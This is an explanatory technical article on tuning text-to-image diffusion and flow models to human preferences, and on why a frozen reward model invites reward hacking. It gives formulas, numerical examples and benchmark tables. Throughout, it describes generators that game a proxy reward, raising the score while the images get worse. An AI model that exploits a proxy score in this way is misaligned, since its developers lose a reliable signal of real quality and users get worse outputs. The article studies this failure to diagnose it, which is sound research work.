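# Why text-to-image diffusion models aligned to human preferences can produce misaligned images when the reward model and the generator are trained separately

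## How an image generator is tuned to human preferences in two stages

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into an image. Many of these generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. They train on very large collections of captioned images and learn roughly what images with a given caption tend to look like. This training does not directly teach them which of two plausible images a person would prefer, so developers usually add a round of tuning afterwards. They borrowed this step from chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

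The tuning usually has two stages. Researchers first collect people's choices between pairs of images and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then freeze the reward model and train the generator to produce images that the reward model scores highly. This often improves the images, but it can also make them worse even as the score keeps rising. Objects from the prompt may go missing, textures may turn strange, or all the images for a prompt may start to look alike.

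### How noise becomes an image

A diffusion model learns by repairing images that its trainers have deliberately spoiled. Take a clean image x_0 and a block of random noise ε of the same size. Training picks a random step t between 1 and T and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The coefficient ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so x_1 is almost the clean image and x_T almost pure noise. The network receives x_t, the step number and the prompt c, and it has to predict the noise ε. Its loss is the denoising error, the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction ε_θ, which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, set out for the case without a prompt. With the prompt among the inputs it reads

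‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where θ stands for the weights of the network. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, removes a part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for dozens of steps until a clean image remains. The prompt enters at every step. Most large models do all this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

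Flow models replace the noise schedule with a path from noise to image, usually a straight line. A point on the line is (1 − s)·noise + s·image, with s running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity along the line, which is image minus noise. The loss is again a squared error (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). From here on, "denoising error" refers to the squared error for both kinds of model.

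This error gives no extra weight to the flaws a person would notice first. A sixth finger affects it only through the noise values in that patch of the image. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) attributes both wrong counts and wrong colors to training that favors likely images, which may not be faithful to the prompt.

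One common device strengthens the prompt without any tuning. In classifier-free guidance the network learns to predict noise both with the prompt and without it, because training leaves the prompt out of some examples. At each sampling step the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates from one to the other:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, no prompt) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, no prompt)]

The term in brackets is how much the prompt changes the prediction, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 1, this gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values push the image further toward the prompt but usually make the images less varied. People tend to prefer stronger guidance, at least up to a point. In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), users who compared images made at different scales usually chose a scale of 9 over a scale of 3. Since guidance changes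 the images but not the weights, a fair comparison between a tuned and an untuned generator must use the same guidance scale for both.

### Stage one: from choices to a score

For a given prompt, a person looks at two images and picks the better one. The chosen image is the winner, x_w, the other the loser, x_l, and the two form a preference pair. The reward model takes an image and its prompt and returns a single number, r(x, c). Most reward models connect these numbers with people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

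P(winner preferred) = exp(r_w) / [exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)] = σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w and r_l are the scores of the two images, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to minimize −log σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over all the pairs. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin add the most to the loss and move the weights most, while pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing.

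The formula uses only the differences between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models, shows that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If a castle scores 2 for one prompt and a cat scores 1 for another, the castle is therefore not necessarily the better picture. The formula also assumes that each image has a single level of quality for its prompt, and it treats disagreement between people as noise around that level.

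A vote also doesn't record why the annotator preferred an image. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) note in *Human Preference Score v2* that their annotators' choices may reflect how well an image matches the text or how attractive it is, and that the two can conflict. Each pair gives the reward model only one bit, so it has to learn the trade-off from many pairs.

Five reward models appear often in the literature on image tuning. Each starts from a network that other researchers had already trained to relate images to text, such as CLIP, which encodes images and text as vectors so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions.

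- ImageReward builds on BLIP, a network of the same general kind as CLIP. Xu and colleagues fitted it to comparisons by trained annotators, who ranked images for prompts from real users; the full collection has 136,892 pairs on 8,878 prompts.
- PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues fitted to 583,747 examples from a public web application, where people judged images for their own prompts and could declare a tie.
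- HPSv2, also built on CLIP, comes from a dataset of 798,090 choices by hired annotators, who compared images from nine generators and some real photographs.
- HPSv3 uses a newer vision-language model, that is, a language model that also accepts images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.17 million comparisons for it, with high-quality photographs among the images; nine to nineteen annotators judged each pair, except for a portion that records the choices of users of the image service Midjourney.
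- UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained on about 236,000 samples from existing image and video datasets. It answers in words, with a rating or with a statement of which image is better, so its training loss is the ordinary one for predicting text and not the Bradley–Terry loss.

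The Bradley–Terry recipe also has variants. For a tie, PickScore's training target is a probability of one half for each image. HPSv3 replaces the single score with a bell curve with a mean and a spread, so the model need not strongly prefer one image when annotators could easily have chosen the other.

### Stage two: raising the score

For each prompt the generator defines a probability distribution over images, p_θ(x | c). Stage two changes its weights so as to maximize

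E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the images that the generator currently makes. In the second, p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over images from the tuned generator, of log[p_θ(x | c)/p_ref(x | c)]. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model produces more images that the reference model would rarely make. The number β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model is accurate and stops the tuned model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

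The reward model scores only the finished image, after dozens of denoising steps. Reinforcement learning handles this by treating each step as an action and the whole run as one attempt, with the generator called the "policy". A common version generates a group of images for the same prompt, then raises the probability of the steps that produced above-average images and lowers it for the rest. A flow model's steps are deterministic, so these methods first add some randomness to them. Another method passes the reward model's gradient back through the image and into the generator's weights, which is possible because the reward model is a differentiable network. Xu and colleagues do this from a randomly chosen late step, and they anchor the generator by adding the original denoising error on ordinary captioned images to the loss instead of a KL penalty.

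The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution. If training could search over all possible distributions, it would end at

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

or, without the constant, p* ∝ p_ref · exp(r/β). Each image keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z(c) is the sum of these products over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one; nobody can compute it in practice. A large β leaves the reference model almost as it was, while a small β concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring images. An image to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. (Direct preference methods such as Diffusion-DPO turn this formula around and train the generator on preference pairs with no separate reward model.)

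Dividing the formula for one image by the formula for another removes Z. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write out the result for image generators:

p*(x_1)/p*(x_2) = [p_ref(x_1)/p_ref(x_2)] · exp[(r_1 − r_2)/β]

Suppose two images were equally likely before tuning and their scores differ by one point. With β = 1, the higher-scoring image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely. If the reward model ranks the two images in the opposite order from people, the solution favors the worse image by the same factor. Real training moves toward p* but stops before reaching it, which is one reason the number of training steps matters as much as β.

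### What counts as a misaligned image

People call an image misaligned for three different faults. It can fail to match the prompt, for example by showing two dogs when the user asked for three, or by putting a red cube on the wrong side of a blue one. It can be malformed, with the distorted, incomplete and duplicated limbs that Xu and colleagues list, or with blur and stray artifacts. Or it can get a higher reward score than people's liking for it justifies.

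Unlike the other two faults, over-scoring can't be detected from the image alone, because it is a mismatch between the reward model and the people whose judgment its score represents. A picture may show everything in the prompt, with sound anatomy, and still have the extreme color saturation that He and colleagues mention as a typical way to get a high score. Missing objects and bad hands are common in generators that nobody has tuned, so a wrong count after tuning is weak evidence against the reward model until one knows how often the reference model got the count wrong.

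The formal definition of reward hacking builds in this comparison. Call the reward model's score the proxy reward, r, and the human judgment it stands for the true reward, R. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, first require that r and R correlate positively on the behavior of a base policy, which for image tuning is the reference model. Let p̂ be a generator that is optimal for the proxy, meaning that no other reaches a higher expected r. Reward hacking occurs when

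E[R] under p̂ < E[R] under p_ref

Hacking means that the generator with the highest score does worse with people than the generator from before tuning. This definition considers the score alone, without the KL penalty, so the penalty is a defense against hacking. In one example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as the proxy for short commutes. The two go together in ordinary driving, but the policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars on the highway move freely while everyone else waits.

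The definition requires correlation because maximizing the exact opposite of what people want would also lower the true reward, but nobody would call that opposite a proxy. He and colleagues apply the definition to image generators without this requirement. The omission should seldom matter for a reward model fitted to human choices, as long as that model works at least passably on the reference model's images.

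Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use an older definition that is much easier to meet. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, every proxy is hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward or one of the two is constant. This standard is too strict to separate good reward models from bad ones, but it does explain why a perfectly safe one isn't available. They also describe how a bad run typically goes, with the true reward rising alongside the proxy for a while and then collapsing as the proxy keeps rising. Papers on image tuning often call this reward hacking as soon as the decline begins, whereas the definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires the generator's true reward to fall below its starting point.

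Nobody can compute the true reward, so experiments estimate it. Human votes come closest. Raters compare images that two generators made from the same prompts, which gives a win rate. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects appear in the right number, color and position. OCR accuracy measures how closely the text that recognition software reads in an image matches the text requested in the prompt. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, a rough measure of whether they match. The aesthetic score comes from a predictor trained on people's ratings of individual images, and is calculated without using the prompt.

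The reward models from stage one are also used to evaluate generated images, and any automatic metric can be used as the reward in stage two. Once a metric is the reward, a rise in its score shows only that the optimization worked. Evidence that the images improved has to come from people or from a metric that was not used in training.

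## Why a reward model fitted first and then frozen goes wrong during training

Two-stage tuning collects human judgments of images only in the first stage, then freezes the reward model before training the generator. As the generator changes, the reward model scores images that nobody judged, made by a version of the generator that didn't exist when the judgments were collected.

He and colleagues trace reward hacking in image generators to this arrangement. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same problem in a survey that deals mostly with language models. The argument has four steps:

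1. A reward model predicts people's choices well mainly for images like those in its training pairs.
2. Tuning changes which images the generator makes.
3. The change favors images with high scores, including images that the reward model overrates.
4. Nobody votes on the new images, so nothing brings the inflated scores down.

The Bradley–Terry loss used to fit the reward model depends only on the image pairs in the collection. Suppose that in every pair, the image with more fine detail is the better one. One reward model's scores might rise with detail up to a point and another's without limit, and both would fit the votes equally well. Their scores would differ only for grossly over-sharpened images, which the collection doesn't contain. Casper et al. point out that many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data. He et al. go further and describe reward models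 such as ImageReward and HPSv3 as accurate only within their training distribution. "Only" is probably too strong, because these networks start from models trained on very broad collections of images and should keep some accuracy outside that distribution, though the votes themselves don't guarantee it.

Suppose the reward model overrates as many of the reference model's images as it underrates, so that its errors balance out. Training the generator upsets this balance by making the overrated images more likely and the underrated ones less likely. As the generator moves further from the reference model, it also makes more images unlike those in the training pairs, where the reward model's errors may be larger. Casper and colleagues write that a reward model trained in a separate, earlier stage is typically inaccurate off-distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go."

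The usual remedy for the fourth step is to collect new votes every so often while the generator trains. According to Casper and colleagues, the interval matters: if it is too short, much of the information in the votes goes to waste, and if it is too long, the generator reaches regions where the score is unreliable. Freezing the reward model amounts to an interval that never ends. It also makes the trouble harder to notice, because without votes on the current images the developer has only the score to go by, and the score is rising. (Training the two models together has hazards of its own, among them a generator that stops making the varied images that people would need to see to correct the reward.)

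Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the wider problem "objective mismatch". The term comes from robotics and control, where a system often learns a model that predicts how its surroundings will respond and then uses that model to choose actions. Engineers train the model to predict accurately, but better predictions need not lead to better actions. Tuning on human feedback involves three different objectives: the reward model minimizes its error on a fixed set of votes, the generator maximizes the reward model's score, and the developers judge the result with another measure. Lambert and Calandra observe that no calculation links the three. Practitioners still tend to assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is going up.

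*The Alignment Ceiling* also reports that reward models for language typically agree with held-out votes only 60–75% of the time. Even this figure is little guide to how well they judge a tuned model's outputs, because the held-out votes usually come from the same collection as the training votes. The paper is a position paper about chatbots and presents no experiments, so it supports the argument mainly by stating the assumption explicitly.

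### What two-stage training leaves out

Stage one fits the reward model by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over a fixed set of votes. The generator does not appear in that loss, so the images it later makes have no influence on which images the reward model learns to score accurately.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, replace the two separate problems with a single bilevel problem, which means an optimization that contains another optimization. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, write a version with the KL penalty for language models. With images in place of text, it reads

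minimize over r: E over pairs from p*_r [ −log σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)) ]

where p*_r = argmax over p of E over images from p [ r(x, c) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The loss is the same as before, but the pairs people vote on now come from p*_r, the generator that results from training on r. Changing the reward model therefore changes the generator, which changes the images on which the reward model has to be accurate.

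Solving this problem by gradient descent requires computing how the loss changes when the reward model's weights change slightly. This gradient has two parts. The first is the ordinary gradient from stage one, which measures how the changed scores fit the votes on the current image pairs. The second arises because a slightly different reward would lead the generator to make slightly different images, which would change the loss. Two-stage training omits the second part and computes the first on old images.

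Collecting new votes on new images fixes only the second of these omissions. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore criticize even procedures that alternate between tuning the policy and refitting the reward. Those procedures use fresh data, but they refit the reward model without accounting for how the data depends on the reward. A reward model that stays frozen throughout training is the extreme case.

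The missing part of the gradient is hard to compute because it depends on how the fully trained generator would respond to a change in the reward. The exact formula contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the generator. Ding and colleagues consider computing this inverse infeasible for models with billions of weights and warn that approximations to it can be arbitrarily bad. They avoid the inverse by using the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective to express the reward through the policy, which turns the two nested problems into one.

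The evidence that the missing dependence matters comes from outside image generation. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated robots, in the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World, and report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task. Ding and colleagues tested theirs on language models, where it did better than earlier methods that alternate between the two stages. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) is mainly theoretical and proves that an algorithm for the bilevel problem converges under certain assumptions when neural networks represent the reward and the policy. The bilevel formulation identifies what two-stage training ignores, but these papers don't measure how much harm that does in image generation.

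The formulation also has a limit of its own. Its outer objective measures how well the reward model predicts votes, and it contains no term for how good the images are. A reward model could lower this loss by steering the generator toward pairs in which the better image is obvious. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only accurate predictions of people's votes on the images that the generator now makes. (PARL's general form allows other outer objectives, but its version of human feedback uses this one.)

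### A small error on a rare image

The formula that He and colleagues give for the odds between two images shows how little error is needed. Take one prompt and two images. One is good. The other has a flaw, perhaps an extra finger on an otherwise attractive portrait, and the reference model makes it 100 times less often. People prefer the good image, but the reward model scores the flawed one 0.5 higher. This is a modest mistake: under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 amounts to predicting that 62% of people would choose the flawed image. After complete optimization, the odds of flawed to good are

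0.01 · exp(0.5/β)

| β | Factor from the reward | Odds of flawed to good | Flawed share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 220 | 99.5% |

At β = 0.2, the flawed image is still less common than the good one, although tuning has made the ratio of flawed to good images 12 times as high. At β = 0.05, the good image has almost disappeared. The two are equally likely at β = 0.5/ln 100, or about 0.11. The reward model is the same in every row, so how much harm its error does depends on how strongly the generator is optimized for its score.

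The rarity of a flawed image offers less protection than one might expect, because the break-even value of β depends on rarity only through its logarithm. If the flawed image were 10,000 times rarer than the good one, instead of 100 times, the break-even value would fall only from 0.11 to 0.054.

This also explains why stage one can miss such an error. Suppose the flaw appears in one of every 10,000 images from the reference model, and the votes cover 100,000 of its images. About ten of those would show the flaw, and they would barely change a loss averaged over the whole collection. But with the 10,000-to-1 odds above and β = 0.05, the tuned generator would make the flawed image about twice as often as the good one. Votes on the tuned generator's images would reveal the error almost immediately.

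The numbers describe the end point of the optimization, which real training doesn't reach. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the odds as halving β. The formula also compares single images, but a real flaw can occur in a great many, so the flawed images' total share depends on how many there are.

An error in the reward model does damage only if it differs between images for the same prompt, because a constant error cancels in the odds formula. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which scores every output incorrectly but ranks them all correctly. Errors do the most damage when they reverse the order of images for the same prompt.

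### Errors that freezing doesn't cause

New votes would correct a reward model's errors when those errors come from distribution shift. But a reward model can also be wrong about images like those it was trained on, because the votes measured the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues distinguish misgeneralization, in which a reward model learns the wrong pattern from correct labels, from misspecification, in which votes or a single score can't represent what people want.

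Researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of two-dimensional renderings. The hand instead learned to move between the viewer and the object, because viewers couldn't distinguish this from moving toward the object. New judgments would not have helped, because the same viewers would have approved the same behavior again.

In a numerical example from Casper and colleagues, people always value option A at 1. They value option B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit, and at 0 in the 60% where they overlook it. A wins 60% of the votes, although B is worth 4 on average even if the overlooked cases count as 0. A correct count of small objects in the background of an image could be a merit that people often overlook. A reward model fitted to such votes would underrate correct counts from the start, even on images like those in its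 training data.

Disagreement between people has a similar effect. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63–77% among annotators, or between annotators and researchers, in three language-model projects. A single score per image treats the minority's preferences as noise, so the generator learns to produce images the majority prefers.

Separate training can explain only the errors that come from distribution shift. A developer can test whether shift caused a given error by having people vote on the tuned generator's images. If the voters reject images that the reward model prefers, and the reward model had agreed with votes on the reference model's images, shift is the likely cause. If the voters also prefer the tuned images, but a careful check finds the wrong number of objects in them, the error comes from the votes, and retraining the reward model on more such votes would only reinforce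 the same preference.

### The over-optimization curve, in language models and in images

The best-known measurements come from language models. Tracking the true reward throughout training would have taken an enormous number of human votes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human voters and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

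The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If the formula held that far out, the gold score would be back at its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up the practical question that follows, namely how far a developer should let the model drift, given the number of comparisons behind its reward.

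This design suits the question of separate training because it rules out votes that measured the wrong thing as a cause of the decline. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the decline must come from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold score or from how training uses the proxy.

Gao and colleagues next ask whether plain noise would be enough. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both centered on zero and normally distributed. The average true reward of outputs with proxy score s is then

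s · Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs outside the proxy's training distribution. They concede that noise with a different distribution could also produce a decline. Distribution shift is therefore the most plausible cause in this experiment, though the curve alone doesn't prove it.

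The same formula gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a newly fitted reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Refitting adds b · d · log k, so doubling the number of stages, k, adds the same amount whether it goes from one to two or from eight to sixteen. Refitting doesn't change the constant a, which Gao and colleagues think reflects the loss from noise. They derived this result under simplifying assumptions, such as that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, and didn't test it. The result is consistent with work described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), in which repeated refitting on new human feedback slowed over-optimization but brought smaller gains each time.

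Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report the closest counterpart for images in *MEND*, which proposes a method for tuning flow models. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 200 updates, once with PickScore as the reward and once with an aesthetic score, and evaluated both runs with metrics they had not used in training.

| Updates | PickScore run: PickScore (trained) | PickScore run: HPSv3 | Aesthetic run: aesthetic score (trained) | Aesthetic run: CLIPScore | Aesthetic run: HPSv3 |
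|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.62 | −6.58 | 5.16 | 0.239 | −6.58 |
| 50 | 23.15 | 2.93 | 8.84 | 0.155 | −5.90 |
| 100 | 23.47 | 3.02 | 9.35 | 0.123 | −6.28 |
| 150 | 23.65 | 3.31 | 9.53 | 0.107 | −6.76 |
| 200 | 23.78 | 3.34 | 9.66 | 0.099 | −6.71 |

In the PickScore run, the held-out HPSv3 score jumped at first and then nearly levelled off, without falling. The jump is less impressive than it looks because the untuned model started at −6.58 with a guidance scale of 1, and raising the scale to 4.5 brings it to 2.85 on the same prompts without any tuning. In a second PickScore run, HPSv3 peaked at update 60 while PickScore kept climbing. In a run trained on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, HPSv3 fell between updates 100 and 200 as the HPSv2.1 score rose.

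The aesthetic run is closer to the curve from language models. HPSv3 improves a little, then drops below its starting value, and CLIPScore falls by more than half. This is poor evidence for the shift argument, however, because the aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input and so cannot penalize a picture of the wrong thing, even on familiar images. The largest collapse in these experiments is therefore mostly due to misspecification. With the reward models fitted to human choices, the decline is milder or absent within 200 updates. All of these measurements are automatic. HPSv3 and PickScore were both trained on people's choices between images and may share some errors, so both could miss the same flaw.

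Other image experiments suggest causes besides a stale reward model. *ReDiF* (2025) trains a fast image generator to imitate a slower one, using a reward computed from encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. The reward stayed at its maximum or kept rising after the images had stopped improving, and with longer training the images acquired regular artifacts that the reward didn't penalize. The paper attributes this to changes in an image that hardly alter the encoders' output. This insensitivity doesn't depend on how far the generator has moved. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that when flow models are trained by reinforcement learning, gains in the proxy score match real gains for only a short period. It attributes this partly to the optimizer, in which a rule meant to limit the size of each update fails to limit overconfident ones.

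A further result makes it doubtful that the separate network is the essential problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines language models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate, frozen reward network to exploit, and uses GPT-4 to judge their outputs. The models' win rates follow the formula that Gao and colleagues found, which fits them with half the error of a simple quadratic. The models still learn from a fixed collection of pairs, so here too nobody labels the new outputs as the model changes.

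## What preference reward models measure and what they miss

Researchers can check a reward model for errors before using it to train a generator. They give it existing images with their prompts and see whether its scores rank the images correctly. Depending on the test, the correct ranking is based on people's votes, a factual question about the image, or the presence of a visible defect. A reward model can do well on one of these tests and fail another.

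### Agreement with votes

The most common test counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the image that people chose. Guessing would be right half the time. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on four collections of votes. Two of these are HPDv2 and HPDv3, on which HPSv2 and HPSv3 were trained. HPDv3 adds images from more recent generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.

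| Scorer | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic votes | ImageReward votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (not trained on votes) | 65.1% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| DiT-Reward | 85.6% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 67.0% |

DiT-Reward, the newest of these, uses the same training data as HPSv3 but starts from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and computes its score from that generator's internal representations.

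HPSv2's accuracy is 18 points lower on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. Some of that drop must come from harder pairs, because HPSv3, which was trained on votes from both collections, drops 8.5 points. The remaining 9.5 points or so would fit an older reward model judging newer images less well, although HPSv3's stronger starting network may also explain some of the difference. ImageReward's accuracy on HPDv3 is 58.6%, not far above chance.

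No reward model could reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree about which image is better. Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, report average annotator agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. Even twenty professional artists, who judged 600 pairs to create a qualifying test for the annotators, agreed only 80% of the time.

Accuracy is also an average over all kinds of pairs, so it doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A reward model that is wrong about a random fifth of pairs is less of a problem for training than one that is always wrong about the same kind of image.

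### One vote for several qualities

The projects that collected votes gave people different instructions, which *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) compares. Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's votes, asked users to click the image they personally preferred. The HPD projects asked people to rank images, considering personal taste, image quality and the match with the text. ImageReward's annotators had to consider the match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HPDv2, image quality took precedence over the match with the text.

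A reward model fitted to human preference votes combines an image's qualities into a single score, so strength in one can offset a failure in another. Suppose a prompt asks for five objects and, based on the votes, the model subtracts 0.8 points for a missing object and adds 1.0 for attractive lighting. A beautifully lit image with four of the objects then scores 0.2 higher than a plain image with all five, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that it would win 55% of the votes. Even if that prediction is accurate, a user who needed all five objects gets the wrong image, and the score doesn't show that an object is missing.

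A reward model may also learn less about prompt adherence than the votes contain. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two images in a pair often differ in style, artifacts and content at once, so a network can predict many votes from looks alone. If the prettier image is also the more faithful one in 90 pairs out of 100, only the other ten can train the network to check the image against the prompt.

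To test prompt adherence separately, Su and colleagues have the reward model score the same image with a correct description and with a wrong one. The model passes if the correct description scores higher. Because the image doesn't change, its appearance can't explain the difference in scores. The descriptions come from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground reorders the words, WhatsUp changes an object's location, CV-Count changes a number, and one part of SugarCrepe swaps attributes between objects.

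| Scorer | Agreement with ImageReward votes | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Count | SugarCrepe, exchanged attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 83.9% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 64.9% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 67.0% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (not trained on image votes) | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 95.7% |

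The three older reward models do no better than chance on positions and only slightly better than chance on counts. They do use the prompt to some extent. When the wrong description contains an extra object or attribute, ImageReward scores the correct one higher 96% of the time. HPSv3 does so only 80% of the time, although it is much larger and does far better on positions.

The last row of the table is a general vision-language model, which Su and colleagues identify as the network HPSv3 started from. They scored images with it by asking whether each was a good image of the description and taking the probability of "Yes". It agrees with votes less often than HPSv3 but does better on all four tests of understanding in the table, so fitting the votes seems to have damaged an ability the network already had. The comparison may not be exact, because Ma and colleagues say HPSv3 started from the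 earlier Qwen2-VL. Su and colleagues also tested this themselves by fitting a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to ImageReward's votes. Its visual understanding declined even when training could change only a small part of the network. Training the probability of "Yes" directly, instead of adding a new output for the score, preserved most of the understanding but lowered agreement with votes by about two points.

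The swap test is hard to interpret because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. A reward model could rank images correctly for every prompt and still fail the swap test because it gives all images higher scores under one of the two descriptions. Su and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by having a reward model trained partly on swapped prompts choose the best of several images for the same prompt. Its choices scored 4.0% higher on GenEval, on average, than those of the reward models they compared it with. Poor performance on the swap test therefore seems to matter for ordinary rankings too, though probably less than one would expect from the near-chance results.

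More votes of the same kind don't obviously help. HPSv3's collection is more than eight times the size of ImageReward's, yet HPSv3 falls well short of a general vision-language model on these tests. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to around 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. Its developers say it measures overall preference and doesn't explicitly monitor prompt adherence, and they add separate scores for requested and unwanted content.

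### Votes against a checklist

The votes themselves may be a poor measure of prompt adherence. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts from Arena, a public site where users enter a prompt and vote between images from two generators. The site ranks generators by these votes. Ban and colleagues, some of whom work for the company behind the site, picked 310 especially demanding prompts, averaging about 430 words. A language model broke each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions, such as whether an object is present and whether it has the right color. A vision-language model then answered the questions for each image. If an object was missing, every question about its attributes counted as failed.

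The checklist appears to be fairly reliable. A person also answered 1,810 questions about simpler prompts, and the judge used for this ranking was right on 93% of them. When a different language model wrote the questions, no generator moved more than one place in the ranking.

Images from eleven generators passed between 52.3% and 85.5% of the checklist questions on average. Recraft V4 came fourth on the checklist but tenth in votes, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth on the checklist and fifth in votes. However, the same three generators lead both rankings, the same one comes last, and the overall rank correlation is about 0.65. Votes therefore carry information about prompt adherence, but not enough to order generators of similar popularity. This is a weaker claim than Ban and colleagues' conclusion that a high rank in the votes fails to predict faithfulness to the prompt. The two rankings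 also use different prompts, since the votes cover everything that users enter and the checklist covers only unusually long requests.

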